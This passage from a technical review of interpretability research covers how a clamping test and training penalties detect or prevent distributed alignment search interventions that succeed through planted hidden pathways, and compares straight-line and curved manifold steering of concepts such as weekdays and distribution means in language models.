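4. Measure how much of the decision disappears. If LD is the logit difference after the intervention and LD_c is its value with clamping, then

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD-LD_c)\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}.$$

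If the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping lowers it to −1, and the natural median is 2.5, HPC is 2. Divergence that has no effect on the later layers gives a score of 0. The test requires natural prompts and access to the model, but it doesn't require knowing where a hidden pathway might be.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models for wrong-mechanism successes on the gender task. The last column uses a variant that first moves each later layer's activations onto a flat approximation of the 30 nearest natural activations.

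| Planted pathway | Distance at the edited layer | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Distributed | 0.31–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| In-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

Across both tasks, clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. Liu and Chen treat the scores as a sanity check, because these pathways push individual neurons out of range, which is what the test detects. For silent pathways, they defined the right answer by switching the pathway off, and clamping does nearly the same thing.

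The in-range pathways are the harder test. On the three larger models, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 across both tasks. Projection helped in both Pythia models (0.73 to 0.85) and for agreement in Qwen (0.85), but not for gender in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57). Clamping covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss pathways through attention, and later layers may compensate for the clamped neurons. Individual scores are also noisy. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21.

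### How often unmodified models use hidden pathways

Hidden pathways are a much bigger problem when the intervention is trained. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. In 81 to 100% of its successes on the gender task, most of the margin came from the planted units. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen. They also barred DAS from using the 32 directions along which states varied most or the direction it had found in the original model. This restricted DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26% of gender examples in GPT-2, always through the planted pathways.

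These figures show what DAS does when a convenient pathway exists. To investigate how often one exists, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and counted the successful interventions with an HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions had an HPC above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen.

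Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. When Liu and Chen excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement (32%) scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on gender. When they excluded the top four directions, 47 of 155 successes on agreement (30%) did. All these cases were edits to the final token at layer 20. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one main direction excluded scored above 1. Restricted DAS probably succeeded in Pythia because the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions.

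The Qwen cases are only candidate wrong-mechanism successes, because nobody knows the true mechanism. The low rates elsewhere suggest that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on pushing individual neurons outside their normal ranges. Unusual combinations of normal activations could still be common, because the check mostly misses them. In models with planted pathways, the same cut-off detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when all neurons stayed in range.

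### What a measured threshold belongs to

A threshold sweep can push the state off the natural distribution before the output flips. Liu and Chen took a direction that DAS had learned in an unmodified model, added the planted pathways, and scaled the direction's swaps by 0.2 to 4. In the Pythia models, 39 to 63% of the successful swaps on gender got most of their margin from the silent, hijack or distributed pathways. Liu and Chen designed half of the units to respond when swaps overshoot, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary models. But the results show that a flip at a large perturbation may come from a different mechanism than the one the direction controls at natural strengths.

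An experimenter can reduce this risk by expressing the step as a multiple of the difference between natural states. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does something similar for an edit that subtracts λ times an interaction term from the state. At λ = 1, the edited state is what adding two contributions would give. Above λ = 1, the paper treats the states as unnatural and interprets only the order of the effects, not their size.

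Keeping the intervention below the natural difference is not enough, since in the earlier example a gate opened at only 0.67 times the mean difference. Running the sweep again with the later neurons clamped would help. In that example, clamping holds u₃ at zero, and the flip moves from 0.67 to 1, where a gate that natural A states use begins to open. Comparing the two whole curves is better than comparing only the thresholds, because the margin is close to zero at a flip and even a slight side effect of clamping could reverse the answer. If the curves agree, the flip doesn't depend on overdriven MLP neurons at the final position.

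### Keeping edited states close to natural ones

Another approach is to prevent the divergence during training. Grant and colleagues add a *counterfactual latent* (CL) loss to DAS. For each intervention, they find natural states that already have the variable values the edit is supposed to produce, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The loss penalises the edited state $\hat h$ for differing from the target in position or direction:

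$$\mathcal L_{CL}=\tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{CL}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL}).$$

In the 7-billion-parameter DAS experiment, a small weight on this loss reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the interventions.

A variant that applies the loss only to the subspaces DAS finds also worked on a small artificial task with ten classes. The distance along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, larger divergence was associated with lower accuracy on these new classes and accounted for 73% of the variance in that accuracy. This suggests that reducing divergence has a practical benefit, at least in a setting where the experimenters knew the correct dimensions.

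The loss requires a causal model that specifies the variables, as well as natural examples with the right combination of values. Grant and colleagues had to generate additional inputs to get such examples for the language model. The target is an average of natural states, which may not behave like a natural state, as with the midpoint of the two A states. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

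*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead trains a diffusion model on a language model's hidden states and uses it to move steered states back towards natural ones, without assuming that natural states fill a flat subspace. Like the CL loss, this corrects the state at the edited layer, but Liu and Chen found that being close to natural states there does not guarantee the right mechanism.

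Liu and Chen's own penalty, applied while training DAS, discourages later MLP activations from leaving the subspace they occupy in natural runs with the intended answer. In GPT-2 with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the penalty lowered the success rate on the gender task from 94–98% to 87–89%. The share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, so DAS had found a direction that works through the model's own computation.

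With the genuine directions unavailable, restricted DAS succeeded less often under the penalty, but 92 to 100% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty can guide training towards a genuine mechanism if one is available, but a success under the penalty doesn't show that training found one. Liu and Chen have tried the penalty only in GPT-2.

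## Moving along curved paths instead of straight lines

A steering vector represents a concept as a quantity that increases or decreases along a straight line. This suits a contrast such as male and female, but days, months and numbers have many values in a fixed order, and the states a network normally produces for them often lie on a curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average states for the seven days of the week form a rough circle in calendar order. A straight line between two days passes through the inside of the circle, away from the average states of the days in between.

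How far a straight line strays from the curve depends on how far apart the two values are. On a perfect circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.10 inside the circle. The midpoint from Monday to Thursday is 0.78 inside, close to the centre, which is equally far from every day.

To follow a curve γ, an experimenter needs an encoder e that estimates a state's current position on it. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, then moves the position by α and adds

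$$\nu_\alpha(x)=\gamma\big(e(x)+\alpha\big)-\gamma\big(e(x)\big).$$

If γ is a straight line with direction w, this reduces to αw, the ordinary steering vector. On a circle, the vector depends on the starting value. The step from Thursday to Friday points 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday, so no single vector can move every day to the next.

### Fitting a curve to the states and another to the outputs

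In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and gave it similar tasks about months, letters and ages. They fitted two manifolds, which are curves for these tasks.

1. They saved the last token's state at layer 28 of 32 for each question and kept the 64 directions along which these states varied most.
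2. They averaged the states of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
3. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through these points in order. This is the *activation manifold*. It forms a closed loop for days and months and an open curve for letters and ages.
4. They averaged the output probabilities in the same way, with one extra entry for all tokens that are not possible answers. A spline through the square roots of these probabilities is the *behaviour manifold*.

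Taking square roots makes the straight-line distance between two points proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

To steer from one value to another, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along either the straight line or the curve, inserted each into 16 prompts, and recorded the average output. They scored a path by how far its outputs $p_1,\dots,p_{50}$ lay from the nearest points q on the behaviour manifold $\mathcal M_y$:

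$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{50}\ \min_{q\in\mathcal M_y}\Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_{k,i}\,q_i}\Big).$$

A score of 0 means that every output lies on the behaviour manifold. The table also shows how well two measures of distance between hidden states correlate with distance along the behaviour manifold.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | E, steering along the curve | E, straight steering |
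|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. After the model had learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues could also use curved steering to move its output up or down the grid with little sideways movement.

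They then worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would make the outputs follow the behaviour manifold. The search started from the straight line but ended closer to the activation manifold. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77 to the activation manifold and 0.42 to the straight line. For ages, both fits were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.24.

The score E favours paths that visit the values in order, because the behaviour manifold is built to do so. It counts an even split between Monday and Thursday as unnatural, although a prompt that leaves both days open might well produce one. Some of the difference in E may also come from how much of the hidden state each method overwrote. Straight steering replaced all of it, while steering along the curve replaced only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest from the prompt.

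### Learning the path without labels

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison fairer by replacing the same 64 components in both methods, though it used the instruction-tuned version of the model. The curve's advantage nearly vanished. But neither method steered well. On weekdays, the target day was the most likely token at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs, so the scores may be similar because neither path moved the output much.

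Their own method needs neither labelled answers nor their order. It trains an encoder that turns each hidden state into a short list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. The experimenter supplies only the tokens that count as possible answers. If J is the encoder's Jacobian, a small step Δ has the length

$$\sqrt{\|J\Delta\|^2+\epsilon\|\Delta\|^2},$$

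and an optimiser looks for the shortest path between two values. Steps that change the output are expensive, and the small second term discourages detours through directions that the encoder ignores. On weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated J from the network's own last layers. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, so the encoder is a good substitute there.

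| Task | E, straight | E, fitted curve | E, learned path | Target probability at the end, fitted / learned | Intermediate values visited, fitted / learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 37% / 63% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 / 0.47 | 82% / 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 59% / 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 / 0.79 | 95% / 14% |

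The learned path therefore does better than the fitted curve on the two small sets of values and worse on the two large ones. On the large sets, it skips most of the values in between. It reaches the target more reliably on all four tasks, but it replaces all 4,096 numbers in the state, while the other two methods replace 64 components. In 22 tests with encoders restricted to those 64 components, the learned path steered no better than the straight line. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest running the straight line and the fitted curve on the full state. Until someone does, it's hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the path.

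### Steering the mean of a predicted distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous concept. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the hidden states traced a smooth curve.

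They then steered last-layer states from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted distribution had the right mean but was much too wide. Along a spline through the average states, the mean moved while the width stayed close to 100.

This widening is less obvious than it looks. At the last layer, a halfway step roughly averages the logits. For two exact normal distributions with standard deviation s,

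$$\tfrac12\left[-\frac{(x-300)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(x-700)^2}{2s^2}\right]=-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2s^2}+\text{constant},$$

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the *same* width. Perfect normal predictions would therefore not need a curve here, and the final normalisation should if anything make the result narrower. One possible explanation is that the model gives unlikely numbers too much probability. If no number's probability fell below e⁻⁵ of the peak, then at the halfway point 300 would be 61% as likely as 500, instead of 14%. The curve would then partly reflect the tails of the model's predictions rather than how it represents the mean.

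The model also makes wide predictions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The problem with straight steering is that it changes the width when the experimenter wanted to change only the mean.

Linear probes could still identify which of nine means the prompt had from these curved states, with 87 to 99% accuracy depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Steering along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 also distorted the distribution. A path that combined neighbouring probes preserved the distribution's width, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

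### How much a linear account can absorb

Defenders of linear representations can reply that a curve often lies in a small linear subspace, though they then have to give up the idea that one direction is enough. A circle needs only two dimensions, and each coordinate can be read along a fixed direction. Every point on a spline through seven average states is a weighted sum of those seven points, so the weekday curve fits in at most six dimensions, however it bends.

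Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide evidence for such subspaces. Using DAS on Llama-3.1-8B, they found eight-dimensional subspaces for the starting month or weekday and for the number of steps to add. Swapping either had the intended effect more than 95% of the time. They also found that the model answers by adding numbers rather than by moving around the concept's circle. For "six months after August", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Patching the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". The addition happens at layer 18, but the circle of possible answers appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25.

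So a clear circle in the states doesn't show that the model computes with it. The sum does involve other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. Feucht and colleagues steered the sum by rotating the state on these circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that other components also carry the answer.

Short steps also don't need a curved path, because the gap between a smooth curve and a straight line shrinks roughly with the square of the step length. On the ideal weekday circle, the curved path is 3% longer than the straight one between neighbouring days and 38% longer between Monday and Thursday. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses the ratio of curved to straight path length to decide when to steer a model's persona along a curve. When the ratio for a pair of personas is low, the two paths nearly coincide.

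Many steering tasks concern only two values, such as refusing and complying, with no ordered sequence between them. Even *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), which argues for a nonlinear method, calls the linear hypothesis "surprisingly robust for many tasks". Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested their method on refusal or sycophancy, and note that the right geometry for such concepts may be harder to find.

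### Thresholds around the weekday circle

If a concept varies continuously along a curve, equal steps along the curve should change the output by similar amounts. A fixed direction does not give this prediction, because it does not specify where the concept's other values lie. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the prediction on the weekday circle in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 2, they moved the weekday token's state around a fitted spline in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

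The output changed in seven steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly in between, with plateaus like those between unrelated prompts. The Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 was smallest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like spokes. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, but few layers remain after that point to create a plateau. The steps returned when Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 using Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. A smooth response to steering near the output is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

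They also looked for natural states between the days. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally long step along a time-of-day direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the state inwards along one day's spoke, not around the circle.

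When Gupta and colleagues excluded all weekday words from the output, the steps became smaller but remained, so the output vocabulary can only partly explain them. Days are discrete, however, so this may be an unusually hard test for a continuous account. Colour, age or the mean of a distribution would be a better test, but Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

Even with discrete states, the circle could help to predict thresholds. Suppose each day occupies an equal wedge of the plane, with boundaries halfway between neighbours. The positions of the days then determine how far a state must move from Monday towards Thursday before each change, in multiples of the circle's radius:

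| Path | Monday to Tuesday | Tuesday to Wednesday | Wednesday to Thursday | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 0.45 | 1.35 | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| Straight line | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.95 |

The straight path should leave Monday later and then pass through Tuesday and Wednesday in quick succession, which would resemble the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues saw. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured plateau-breaking angles for rotations towards fixed directions, so their measurements don't test this. Gupta and colleagues located the steps around the circle, but nobody seems to have used a fitted curve to predict thresholds and then measured them along both paths.
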